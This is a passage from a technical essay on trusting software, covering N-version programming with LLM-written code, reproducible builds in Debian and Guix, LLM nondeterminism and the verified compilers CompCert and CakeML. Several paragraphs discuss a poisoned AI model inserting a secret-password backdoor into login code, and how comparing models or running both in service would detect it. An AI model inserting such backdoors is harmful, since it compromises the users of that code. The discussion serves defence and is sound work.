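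Most of them came from the same geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to find the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The faulty versions would therefore wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in versions by several agents, so requiring different languages and tools, as Avizienis's approach might suggest, didn't prevent it.

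Majority voting still reduced failures. Of all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, 68% had no majority failures, compared with 56% of single versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 per version to 131 per group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very faulty version, which had caused 56% of all individual failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times.

This was a single, unusually precise specification, and the agents wrote one version for each combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker models on many more problems. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty and discarded programs that failed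 any of three basic tests.

They then measured the improvement from voting as a share of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time.

| Group | Share of possible improvement, 3 versions | Share of possible improvement, 5 versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two different models | 44% | 44% |

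Three versions raised the success rate from 88% to 90%, and five raised it to 91%. Using different models helped the most, and using different languages helped a little. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made hardly any difference. The most reliable pair of models solved 97% of problems by voting, but the better of the two solved 98% alone.

Failures could also look more independent than they were. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. To check whether values on a grid were connected, they used overall figures such as the grid's size and ignored where the values were.

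Models also make correlated errors outside of code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

It isn't clear whether better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, as did models from the same developer. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures on contest problems overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things, and neither covers the strongest models of late 2026.

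### When two versions each fail 1% of the time

Suppose two versions of a program each fail on 1% of inputs. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of inputs, or 100 in a million. If their failures have a correlation of φ, the probability that both fail is

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* = 0.01.

A correlation of 0 means that the two versions fail independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues measured this correlation, φ, for 146 pairs of versions written in different languages. The table applies typical values from that study to the 1% example. Its third column gives the share of one version's failures where the other also fails.

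| φ | Both fail | Share of failures that coincide | Pairs near this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 40 (zero or below) |
| 0.15 | 0.16% | 16% | 13 |
| 0.65 | 0.65% | 65% | 12 |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 81 |

In more than half of these pairs, the second version failed on every input where the first did. At a correlation of 0.65, joint failures are 65 times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently.

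These figures need some caution because the versions in the study failed much less than 1% of the time, and the table applies their correlations to a less reliable program. The third column is an upper bound on what a comparison would miss, since two versions that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers, which the comparison would detect.

More importantly, the 146 pairs leave out 615 in which at least one version never failed. In those pairs, comparing the two versions would have caught every failure of the other version. A second version was therefore very useful in most pairs and nearly useless in a substantial minority. A company with only two programs and no reference answers would have trouble telling which kind of pair it had.

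### What a second model can catch

Wheeler's dissertation concludes that Knight and Leveson's result doesn't undermine double-compiling. Their programs had to agree on a huge range of inputs, whereas a tester who double-compiles cares about only one, the compiler's source code. The test is also meant to detect a complicated, deliberate change that is very unlikely to appear by accident in two compilers. Wheeler concedes that two compilers might make the same unintentional error on that source code, which the test would miss.

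Much of this carries over to AI models. If an attacker has poisoned one company's model so that the login programs it writes accept a secret password, programs written by another company's model are unlikely to accept the same password, even if both models tend to make the same mistakes in geometry.

But the company has to see the two programs disagree, and tests don't reach inputs like a secret password, so comparing behavior before release would probably reveal nothing. Double-compiling compares entire binaries, so it reveals a backdoor even if nobody has triggered it.

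Running both versions in service is a better defense, because the attacker then supplies the missing input. If the system lets a user in only when both login programs agree, the secret password fails the first time someone tries it. This protects only the outputs the system compares. A program that gave correct answers while sending copies of the data to an attacker would go undetected, unless the system also compared the two programs' network traffic.

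A second model is less useful as a check if the same source has influenced both models. Roesner and Kohno's poisoned benchmark gave the coding agent SICA the same fault whether it ran on Claude or Qwen, so comparing programs from the two versions would have missed it. Planted text could likewise reach several companies' training data.

A comparison also won't reveal a requirement that both models missed. Trail of Bits asked three models to translate `increment`, and all three gave the same answer. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation even if another part of the program had relied on the wrapping.

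Conversely, two correct programs may disagree. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six contest problems because they allowed more than one valid output. Ordinary business requests also allow many valid results. If a company asks two models for a booking system, one may hold an unpaid reservation for ten minutes and the other for an hour, and both may be reasonable. Someone has to decide what the system should do before the company can treat a difference as an error.

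Disagreements between versions can help find such gaps. Ron and colleagues examined two conditions on which some Gemini versions failed, and found that the specification didn't make clear which of two ways to measure an angle it meant. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, and under that rule they sometimes gave different answers. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification four decades earlier.

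## Reproducible builds in Debian and Guix

Wheeler's team couldn't test the copies of GCC that came with Fedora, because nobody had enough information to rebuild them exactly. Most software had the same problem. Compiling a program's published source code produced a binary that differed from the published one even if nobody had tampered with either, so comparing the two couldn't reveal tampering.

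*Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce the same binary, bit for bit. Under this definition, the software's authors or distributors decide which parts of the environment must match. They normally fix the versions of the compiler and every library, but not the time of day. The rebuilder uses the same compiler as the original builder, so comparing the two binaries is simpler than Wheeler's check but can't expose a backdoor in the compiler itself.

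### What one timestamp does

Suppose a program contains this line:

```c
printf("Built on " __DATE__ " at " __TIME__ "\n");
```

If a program records its build time to the second, two people who compile it one second apart will get binaries that differ by at least one byte. Rebuilders usually compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from a whole file, and a single changed byte gives a completely different hash.

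The simplest fix is to delete the line. If the developers want to keep it, they can set the variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which GCC and many other tools use in place of the clock. It holds the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so 1767225600 means midnight UTC on January 1, 2026. Debian takes the value from the latest entry in the package's list of changes, so someone who rebuilds the package ten years later gets the same date in the binary.

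Levsen's slide of common causes of unreproducible builds lists "timestamps" six times, followed by build paths, the names of the folders where builds take place. Wheeler ran into a build-path problem with GCC. Other builds depend on the time zone, the computer's language settings, random numbers, or the order in which the file system lists files. Developers look for such problems with disorderfs, a file system that deliberately introduces irregularities, such as shuffling the order of files in a folder. Another tool, diffoscope, unpacks two builds and shows where they differ.

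### From Tor to Debian

The Tor Project made its web browser reproducible in 2013, using a build tool from Bitcoin's developers. Tor's users include people whom governments would like to identify, so an attacker might break into a developer's computer or pressure the developer. If several people build the browser separately and compare hashes, the attacker has to compromise all of them.

Debian's developers held their first meeting on reproducible builds at their conference that year. Debian had a harder job, because it distributes tens of thousands of packages that other people wrote. By Levsen's count, contributors have fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs, mostly by sending the changes to the original authors.

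Debian measures reproducibility in two ways. One is a stress test that builds each package twice while deliberately changing things such as the date and the folder. In October 2025, 96.3% of the packages for Debian's next release, called forky, passed it on ordinary PC processors, according to statistics from Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work. The other test, which began in 2024, tries to recreate the exact binaries that Debian distributes, using a file in which Debian recorded the original build environment. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team considers this second test the one that matters to users. Levsen gave these results in May 2026:

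| Debian release | Processor | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Forky (next release) | PC (amd64) | 97.2% |
| Forky (next release) | ARM (arm64) | 97.7% |
| Trixie (current release) | PC (amd64) | 95.6% |
| Trixie, security updates only | PC (amd64) | 82.7% |

Only 15 source packages failed in the small group of security updates, but security updates are what people install most urgently.

Debian began to enforce reproducibility on May 9, 2026. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that the next release won't accept new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce, or updates that make existing packages unreproducible. Gevers later invited maintainers to request exceptions for problems they couldn't fix. Older packages that never reproduced can stay for now. Levsen calls full reproducibility a political decision, since Debian could reach it by refusing every package that fails.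 Other distributions are also working toward reproducibility. In *bornhack.dk talk, WIP. almost there*, Levsen (2026) gives Fedora's target as at least 99% of packages and lists some with no easy fix, including the kernel.

Outside Linux distributions, the share of packages that rebuild identically can be much lower. Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that two automated rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. Dietrich's team then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds whose source code matched, it accepted 60.2% and 78.9%. This makes the check usable, but people then have to trust the program to identify harmless differences correctly.

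Users gain little from a reproducible package unless somebody outside Debian rebuilds it. Volunteers can do this with rebuilderd, a program that downloads each published package, rebuilds it and reports whether the result matches. Levsen counts five or six installations for Debian and runs the best-known one himself. In his slides, he encourages others to set up more so that users don't have to put all their trust in him.

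Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration of how a user's computer could apply the results automatically. The computer installs a package only if two independent rebuilders have provided signed confirmation that they reproduced it, and the same rule applies to everything the package depends on. On the computer that Levsen used as an example, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible, so a strict version of this rule would still block some of the software on it.

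### What a rebuild would have caught

The attack on SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020, is the standard example used to argue for reproducible builds. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Attackers put malware on the machine that built Orion. When the compiler started work on Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. SolarWinds signed the result as genuine and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers.

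SolarWinds' stored source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the backdoor. But compiling it on a clean machine would have produced a binary that didn't match the one SolarWinds shipped. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) cites the case as proof that the benefit of reproducible builds isn't hypothetical. Orion's build would have had to be reproducible, though, or the backdoor would have been one difference among many. The source code was also secret, so only SolarWinds or someone it trusted could have done the rebuild.

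In the xz attack of 2024, a rebuild would have matched the distributed library, because the malicious code was already in the files it was built from. The attacker, who had become a maintainer of the xz compression software, hid malicious machine code in two files that looked like test data and added them to the project's public repository. The files were harmless there because nothing extracted the code. The attacker put the build script that extracted it only in the release archives, which distributions download. When a distribution built xz from an archive, the script added the malicious code to the finished library. On some systems, this let the attacker run commands through SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote computer.

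The script inserted the backdoor only when someone was building a package for certain kinds of Linux distribution on a PC processor. Debian rebuilders do this, so an honest rebuild from the same archive would have produced the same backdoor and confirmed the package as genuine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins took about half a second too long.

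The evidence was in the difference between the release archive and the repository. Few people compared them, partly because archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks. The Arch Linux talk *transparent sources for arch linux packages* explains that packagers store a hash of each archive so that they notice if a later download differs. This wouldn't have helped with xz, because its archives were already malicious when packagers first downloaded them.

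Yan Li and colleagues, whose paper Reproducible Builds also summarizes, have since worked on this gap by matching the contents of a release to the point in the repository's history that it came from. The usual shortcut is to trust the version label, which appeared to work for 85% of the 2,984 Python packages they examined. For the rest, their method cut the number of changes an auditor would have to review from more than 10.3 million to under 65,000. Debian also has a new service, debaudit, which checks the integrity of source packages, according to Giraud. Neither would stop a maintainer from putting the whole attack in the public repository, though people would have a better chance of seeing it there.

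### A toolchain from 357 bytes

Rebuilders who share a bad toolchain will agree on a bad result. If everyone started from the tampered NixOS seed that Malka and colleagues made, they would all get the same infected programs. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki make a similar objection in a paper summarized by Reproducible Builds, and propose recording which files a build actually opens.

Bootstrappable builds address the problem by shrinking the seed until a person can inspect it. GNU Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution, used to start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries. Since 2023, it has built its toolchain for PC processors from a program of 357 bytes called hex0. This program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips any comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. For example, it could produce the machine code for `increment` from this text:

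```
8D 47 01   # put n + 1 in eax
C3         # return to the caller
```

One patient person could write out hex0's own 357 bytes in the same form and check each instruction against the processor's manual.

Guix uses hex0 to build a slightly more capable version that can keep track of addresses, then uses that version to build a simple assembler. The assembler builds a very small C compiler, which leads to Mes, a larger program that includes its own C compiler. Mes can compile a modified copy of Tiny C, the compiler that Wheeler used in his first trial. Tiny C compiles a version of GCC from 2001, and Guix builds later versions of GCC starting with that one. At each stage, the input is source code that a person can read.

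Bootstrapping and reproducibility support each other, as Vagrant Cascadian argued in a talk listed by Reproducible Builds (2026). People who bootstrap separately can compare their results only if the builds are reproducible. Bootstrapping removes most of the ready-made programs that could give everyone the same wrong result.

Guix users must still trust some components. The first steps run on an existing Linux kernel, under Guix's own build software and a prebuilt interpreter for its build scripts. A related project, live-bootstrap, can also build the kernel, but its users must still trust the processor and its firmware. They must also trust the source code, because a backdoor written openly into one of GCC's millions of lines would survive the whole process.

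### Unread source code

Levsen says, roughly, that building software reproducibly does not change whether it is secure. A rebuild establishes that a binary came from particular source code, so people who had read that source code could extend their trust to the binary. If an AI agent wrote the source code and nobody read it, there is much less trust to extend.

The rebuild is still useful. AI-written source code is ordinary text, so ordinary toolchains can build it reproducibly. A company could catch a SolarWinds-style attack on its build machine even if no employee had ever read the source code. If an AI reviewer checks the source code, as at Anthropic, a rebuild also shows that customers received the code that was reviewed. If something goes wrong a year later, investigators can read the source code knowing that it matches the program customers received.

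An attack like the one on xz would be easier in a repository that nobody reads. The malicious code could sit in an ordinary source file, and every rebuild would produce the same binary with that code in it.

Debian's high reproducibility figures don't show who wrote the packages or whether anyone read them. According to Debian, its developers' vote on AI-written contributions closed on August 28, 2026. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* reports that the winning option encourages contributors to disclose AI assistance but doesn't require it. A rebuilder therefore still has only the code.

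### Treating the prompt as the source

A company could instead ask people to read the prompt and treat the code as a build product. Monperrus, who had an agent write another agent from a specification, recommends that generated code "be reproducible from a fixed, declared set of inputs". To check this the way Debian checks a binary, a rebuilder would have to give the same model the same prompt and get identical code.

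A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. If the operator sets the model's randomness, or "temperature", to zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so in principle the same prompt should always give the same text.

A language model usually doesn't produce the same output each time it is given the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study from September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

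The differences begin with rounding. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰. When a language model runs, the order of the sums doesn't normally depend on which calculation finishes first. Many engineers thought it did, because a graphics processor does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines tested this by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a processor, and the results were identical every time.

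The actual cause was other people's requests. A server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks. Willison (2025) quotes the study's finding that this also happens on other kinds of processor.

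Thinking Machines rewrote three operations so that they always add the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. The operations were matrix multiplication, attention (which relates each token to earlier ones) and a step that keeps the numbers at a similar scale. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. A speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

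The company published its code, and the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, have since added a deterministic mode. SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34%. Anyone who controls the server and accepts the slowdown can now repeat a run exactly.

Repeating a coding agent's work is harder than repeating a build. An agent runs commands and reads the results, which become part of its next prompt. If a test log contains the time, the prompt will differ on the second run, and the code may too. A rebuilder would have to replay recorded results instead of running the commands again.

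Debian's check works because anyone can download the compiler. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their leading models, so only they could repeat a run exactly, and only while they kept the old model and its software. Old builds can fail even when the software is public. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds, 83% still built, and 94% of those still matched, or about 78% of the total. The most common reason for a failed build was a missing component. If a company retired an unpublished model, outsiders couldn't replace that component. Open-weight models avoid this problem if the rebuilder has suitable hardware.

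### What an identical output establishes

Suppose an independent tester reruns an open-weight model on a recorded prompt and gets the same 500-line program, character for character. The tester can conclude that nobody changed the program after the model wrote it, because even one altered line would not match. A rebuild offers the same protection against an attack like the one on SolarWinds.

Getting the same code from the same prompt doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the prompt may contain the program. If a prompt asks a model to copy out a file exactly, the result will be repeatable and will include any backdoor in the file. Someone has to read the prompt to check for this. If an agent wrote the code, they also have to read everything the agent read while working, which could be longer than the code.

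Identical output does not show that code is correct, since a deterministic compiler with a bug also produces the same output every time. A poisoned model will insert the same backdoor each time, just as a tampered bootstrap seed would in NixOS.

Exact repetition can hide gaps in a specification. Monperrus suggests finding these gaps by giving the specification to two engineers or two models, and running one model several times with some randomness might also work. If the output were deterministic, every run would fill a gap in the same way, and comparing the runs would not reveal it.

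### Signed records

If outsiders can't rerun a model, they may have to rely on a record of what it did. The company that runs the model could sign a record that names the model version and includes hashes of the prompt and the code. The signature would show who made the record and that nobody had altered it since, but outsiders would still have to trust the signer that the record was true. SolarWinds' Orion updates carried a valid company signature even when they contained a backdoor.

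Signed records are already common for ordinary builds. PyPI, for example, accepts signed statements of which repository and build service produced a package. In another paper that Reproducible Builds summarizes, Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz describe a security product whose developers sign each release and also build it on two separate platforms and compare the hashes. They argue that matching hashes protect better against a tampered build than a signed record alone.

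The usual record of AI-written code is a label. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line to its changes naming Claude as a co-author. Under the Linux kernel's guidelines, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line with the tool and model version. Neither line includes the prompt, and a contributor can edit or delete either line. Developers can sign the whole change with their own key, but that only shows that they vouch for the label. Records of both the prompt and the resulting code, signed by the model's provider, don't appear to be in general use.

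A company could keep detailed logs of its agents' runs, as Monperrus advises, but outsiders would have to trust the company not to edit them. Colin Winter raised this problem on the Reproducible Builds mailing list, using the EU's AI Act as an example. The law requires certain systems to keep logs, but not in a form that lets outsiders check whether they have been altered. One remedy is to publish a hash of each log as soon as the run ends. Outsiders could then detect any later change to the log, but not whether it was accurate when it was written.

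Even an imperfect record would help if a tool turned out to be compromised. Cannon points out that if developers record the software used in each build, they can find the builds that used the compromised tool, even if those builds aren't reproducible. Companies could do the same with models. If a company learned in December that the model it used in September had been poisoned, it could list every change that model made and have a person or a different model read those first.

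## CompCert, a compiler proved correct

Rebuilding a program can't show that the compiler translated it correctly. In the mid-2000s, Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French computer science institute, set out to write a C compiler and prove that it translates correctly. They released it in 2008 as CompCert, the compiler that stood out in Yang and colleagues' random tests.

The team wrote the proof in Rocq (then called Coq), a proof assistant, which is software for building mathematical proofs. A person guides Rocq through the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. CompCert's manual estimates that the proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper and that no mathematician would be willing to check it.

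### What the theorem promises

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), writes S ⇓ B to mean that program S can run with observable behavior B. Suppose the compiler accepts source code S and produces compiled code C. If S has no undefined behavior, then for every B,

C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

In other words, the compiled program can do only what the source code permits.

The theorem applies only when the compiler produces code. Leroy points out that a useless compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Ordinary testing has to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

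Observable behavior includes a program's input and output, and whether it finishes normally, stops with an error or runs forever. It leaves out running time and memory use, so the theorem doesn't cover the timing requirements of cryptographic code.

The implication holds in only one direction because C sometimes permits several behaviors. In `f() + g()`, the compiler may choose which function runs first. If both functions print something, the source code permits two different outputs, and the compiled program has to produce only one of them.

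To show why the theorem excludes undefined behavior, Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, an account of using the compiler in industry, give a short example:

```c
int main(void) {
    int t[2];
    t[2] = 1;
    return 0;
}
```

The array has two entries, `t[0]` and `t[1]`, so the assignment writes outside it. The compiled program might overwrite some unused memory and finish normally, or it might overwrite the address to which `main` should return and then continue from a meaningless place in memory. An optimizing compiler might delete the assignment because nothing reads `t`. If a theorem guaranteed one particular outcome, the compiler would have to add a check to array accesses, which C compilers normally don't do because it slows programs down.

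CompCert's formal definition of C settles some cases that the standard leaves undefined, such as integer overflow. Under that definition, when `increment` receives the largest `int`, the result has to wrap around.

The theorem implies that if someone proves the source code always has a certain observable behavior, the compiled program always has it too. People can then check the source code, which is easier than checking the compiled program.

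### A proof for every step

CompCert translates C into assembly language in 15 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Early passes simplify C's loops and spell out its implicit conversions, and later ones assign registers and lay out memory. Each language has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program in that language does. The team proved separately that each pass preserves the program's meaning, so the whole chain does too.

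Each proof works by simulation. The team defines when a state of the program before the pass matches a state of the program after it, and shows that the two programs start in matching states. It then shows that whenever the original program takes a step, the translated one can take a sequence of steps with the same input and output and end in a matching state again. Repeating this argument covers runs of any length.

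This shows that the translated program can do whatever the original does, which is the converse of the theorem. Leroy can derive the theorem from this because the target language is deterministic. The translated program has only one possible behavior for given inputs, so it can't do anything the original doesn't.

The pass that assigns registers is a good example. A processor has only a few registers, but CompCert's intermediate language allows any number of temporary variables. Consider a function that receives `a` and `b`:

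```
x = a + 1
y = x * 2
z = y + b
return z
```

Nothing uses `a` after the first line, so `x` can reuse its register. In the same way, `y` can reuse the register of `x`, and `z` can reuse that of `y`. `b` is needed until the third line, so it must have its own register. Two registers are therefore enough for the five variables.

To prove this pass correct, Leroy has to say when the two programs' states match. The obvious rule is that each variable's register contains its value. But this fails after the first line, when the register assigned to `a` contains `x`. Leroy's rule considers only "live" variables, whose values the program may still use:

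R(v) = R′(φ(v)) for every live variable v.

R gives the variables' values, φ(v) is the location assigned to v, and R′ gives the contents of the locations. After the first line only `x` and `b` are live, and both registers contain the right values. Leroy reports that with this rule, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction.

### An unproved allocator with a proved checker

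Assigning registers well is difficult. Two variables whose values are needed at the same time usually have to go in different registers, and a good assignment also avoids slow memory accesses. The best methods are intricate and hard to prove correct, but their results are easy to check.

Leroy's team therefore didn't prove the routine that chooses the registers, but wrote a checker for its results and proved the checker correct. If the routine put both `x` and `b` in the first register, the checker would detect that both are live after the first line, and compilation would stop with an error.

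This is a form of translation validation, which checks after each run that a compiler's output matches its input, without proving the compiler correct. A checker can have bugs too, so the team proved that any translation the checker accepts preserves the program's meaning. An unproved pass followed by a proved checker then gives the same guarantee as a proved pass. A bug in the allocator can make compilation fail or the program run slowly, but it can't silently produce a wrong program.

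In *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (2010), Rideau and Leroy extended the check to the whole pass, including moving values between registers and memory. Developers can then use a different allocation method without writing new proofs, according to an Inria page on register allocation. CompCert switched to an allocator of this kind in June 2013, according to its website. However, the checker may reject some correct translations, because the general problem of recognizing them is undecidable.

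### Size, speed and use

In 2009 the project had 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2018, according to Kästner and colleagues, the proof had grown to 100,000 lines and had taken six person-years.

Programs compiled with CompCert run somewhat slower than those compiled with GCC with optimization turned on. On Leroy's small set of benchmarks in 2009, they were 7% slower than with GCC's first level of optimization and 12% slower than with its second, but more than twice as fast as with no optimization. According to the current manual, the gap is still about 10% for the first level. CompCert lacks the loop optimizations that other compilers have, and anyone who adds one has to prove it correct.

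This is an improvement for some users, who had always compiled without optimization. MTU, which makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power plants, compiled the engines' control software that way to reduce the risk from compiler errors. After it switched to CompCert with optimization, its estimate of the processor's worst-case load fell by about 28%.

The French nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert in the software platform for its reactor protection systems, which shut a reactor down safely. In March 2026, AbsInt, which sells CompCert, completed the compiler's qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and ATR 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical aviation software could count the use of a compiler as evidence toward certification.

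The proof hasn't replaced testing at these companies. MTU had to run its compiled software on a simulator before trying it on a real engine. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, Berard and Kreckel (2026) expect that Framatome will always have to test the complete system.

### What people still have to trust

About 90% of CompCert's algorithms are proved correct. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything else that has to be correct. They found several bugs, none of them in the verified parts.

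| Trusted part | Bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé report |
|---|---|
| Unproved steps that turn a text file into CompCert's form of C | An array got 3 bytes instead of 4, because CompCert looked up the wrong one of two variables with the same name |
| Formal definitions of assembly languages | Some definitions failed to mention registers that an instruction overwrites |
| Code that expands and prints assembly instructions | Some instructions that multiply and add had their arguments in the wrong order |
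| Rocq's translation of the compiler into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | None that affected CompCert's output |
| Rocq's proof checker | About one critical bug a year, but none behind a known fault in CompCert |

The missing registers probably never led to wrong code, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in them. But a developer could have added a common optimization that used them, completed every proof, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong programs. The proofs would have been valid, but for a processor that behaved slightly differently from the real one.

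Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which prints assembly. One of them made CompCert copy blocks of memory incorrectly, without warning, on four families of processors. Monniaux and Boulmé observe that researchers pay much more attention to the link between Rocq and OCaml, where nobody had found a bug. They recommend ordinary systematic testing of the last stage.

Berard and Kreckel's work reduces the amount of trusted code in this stage. Framatome's software copies many small blocks of memory, which CompCert did slowly and with unproved code. Berard and Kreckel helped move most of the copying work into a proved pass, leaving only a simple one-to-one translation unproved. The change also made the routines that copy incoming signals 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet adopted the change.

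CompCert also passes its assembly code to an ordinary assembler and linker. MTU checks their output with Valex, which compares the finished binary with CompCert's record of the assembly code.

### CakeML and Thompson's backdoor

A compiler with Thompson's backdoor can't satisfy CompCert's theorem, because it produces a login program that accepts a password the source code would reject. So if someone wrote the backdoor into the proved part of CompCert, the proof would fail. But Thompson deleted the backdoor from the source code, and the proof is about CompCert's source code, which an ordinary OCaml compiler turns into the binary that people run. A tampered OCaml compiler could insert a backdoor into that binary, and the proof would still be valid. Silva and Pereira note that none of the guarantees hold if the compiler's binary is compromised.

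CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, closes this gap. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function in another proof assistant, HOL4, and proved it correct. They then had HOL4 work out, by logical steps, what this function produces when its input is the compiler's own source code. The result is a theorem of the form

compile(the compiler's source code) = these bytes.

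Together with the correctness proof, this establishes that the bytes are a correct compiler, except that it may run out of memory. No outside compiler translated the source code, so a backdoor like Thompson's could not have got in at that point. CakeML's website lists the compiler as the largest program its developers have verified with their own tools.

HOL4 is itself a program compiled with ordinary tools. An attacker who tampered with its binary could make it accept a false theorem, and other malware could alter the bytes after HOL4 had produced them. The proof also assumes that the processor matches its formal definition. These attacks look harder than Thompson's, since anyone who repeated the proof on a clean system could expose a false theorem. But CakeML's users still have to trust a proof checker and a processor instead of a compiler.

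### A language model in place of the compiler

In a similar theorem about a language model that turns English requests into programs, S would be a request such as "Add error handling to this function", and S ⇓ B would have to specify exactly which behaviors that request permits. Nobody has such a definition, so a human programmer working from the same request would be no easier to verify. CompCert's manual explains that some of the compiler's own phases, such as the preprocessing of C files, have no proof for the same reason. Without a mathematical specification, no one can state what it would mean for them to be correct.

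The model itself is another obstacle. CompCert's passes are short functions with a separate case for each construct in the language. To prove that a pass translates `a + b` correctly, the team assumes that it translates `a` and `b` correctly and then reasons about the plus sign. A model's weights also define a mathematical function, at least if its operator fixes the order of the arithmetic and turns off the randomness. But no known part of the weights handles only addition, so the proof has no separate case for it to start from. It would have to account for an enormous number of weights on every possible prompt.

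Even with a way around this, the theorem would almost certainly be false. It would have to hold for every input, and models make mistakes even when they work from a precise specification, as in Ron and colleagues' experiment. A better model might be an excellent programmer and go wrong on only one request in a million, but a single mistake is enough to make the theorem false.

Copying the design of CompCert's register allocator might avoid the last two problems. The allocator has no proof and may contain bugs, but the checker rejects its mistakes. A language model could play the same role, and its errors would only waste time. The checker would still need a formal specification of what the program is supposed to do, so a request in English wouldn't be enough.

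### Formal specifications as prompts

Some engineers already write requests that a checker can use. At Framatome, they specify a control system by drawing a diagram. They choose from more than 100 types of ready-made blocks, such as adders and switches, and connect them with lines that carry signals. A code generator turns the diagram into C.

The generator has no correctness proof. Instead, a separate verifier reads the C code and reconstructs the diagram from it. The code must contain every block and connection in the original diagram and no others, and each block must run before the blocks that use its output. Two adders that don't depend on each other can run in either order, so the verifier can't require one exact order. Berard and Kreckel argue that code that passes these checks preserves the meaning of the diagram. The verifier shares no source code with the generator, so that the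 same hidden fault doesn't affect both. CompCert compiles the code only after the code passes the verifier's checks.

A language model could replace the generator without weakening this check, as long as it wrote code simple enough for the verifier to handle. Framatome would gain little, since its generator already works. But the example shows that a program can have a strong guarantee even if the tool that wrote it has none. That guarantee depends on a narrow language in which control engineers can express everything they need. A company that wants a booking system would first have to specify the system just as precisely.

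AI models have also begun to help extend verified compilers. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq describes having Claude Opus 4.6 prove one of its passes correct. CertiRocq compiles functional programs, including those written in Rocq. The developer had tried to write this proof by hand years earlier but gave up because it would take too long. In a short prompt, the developer asked Claude to adapt the published proof of a related pass. Claude wrote proof steps, ran them through Rocq, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for hours without supervision.

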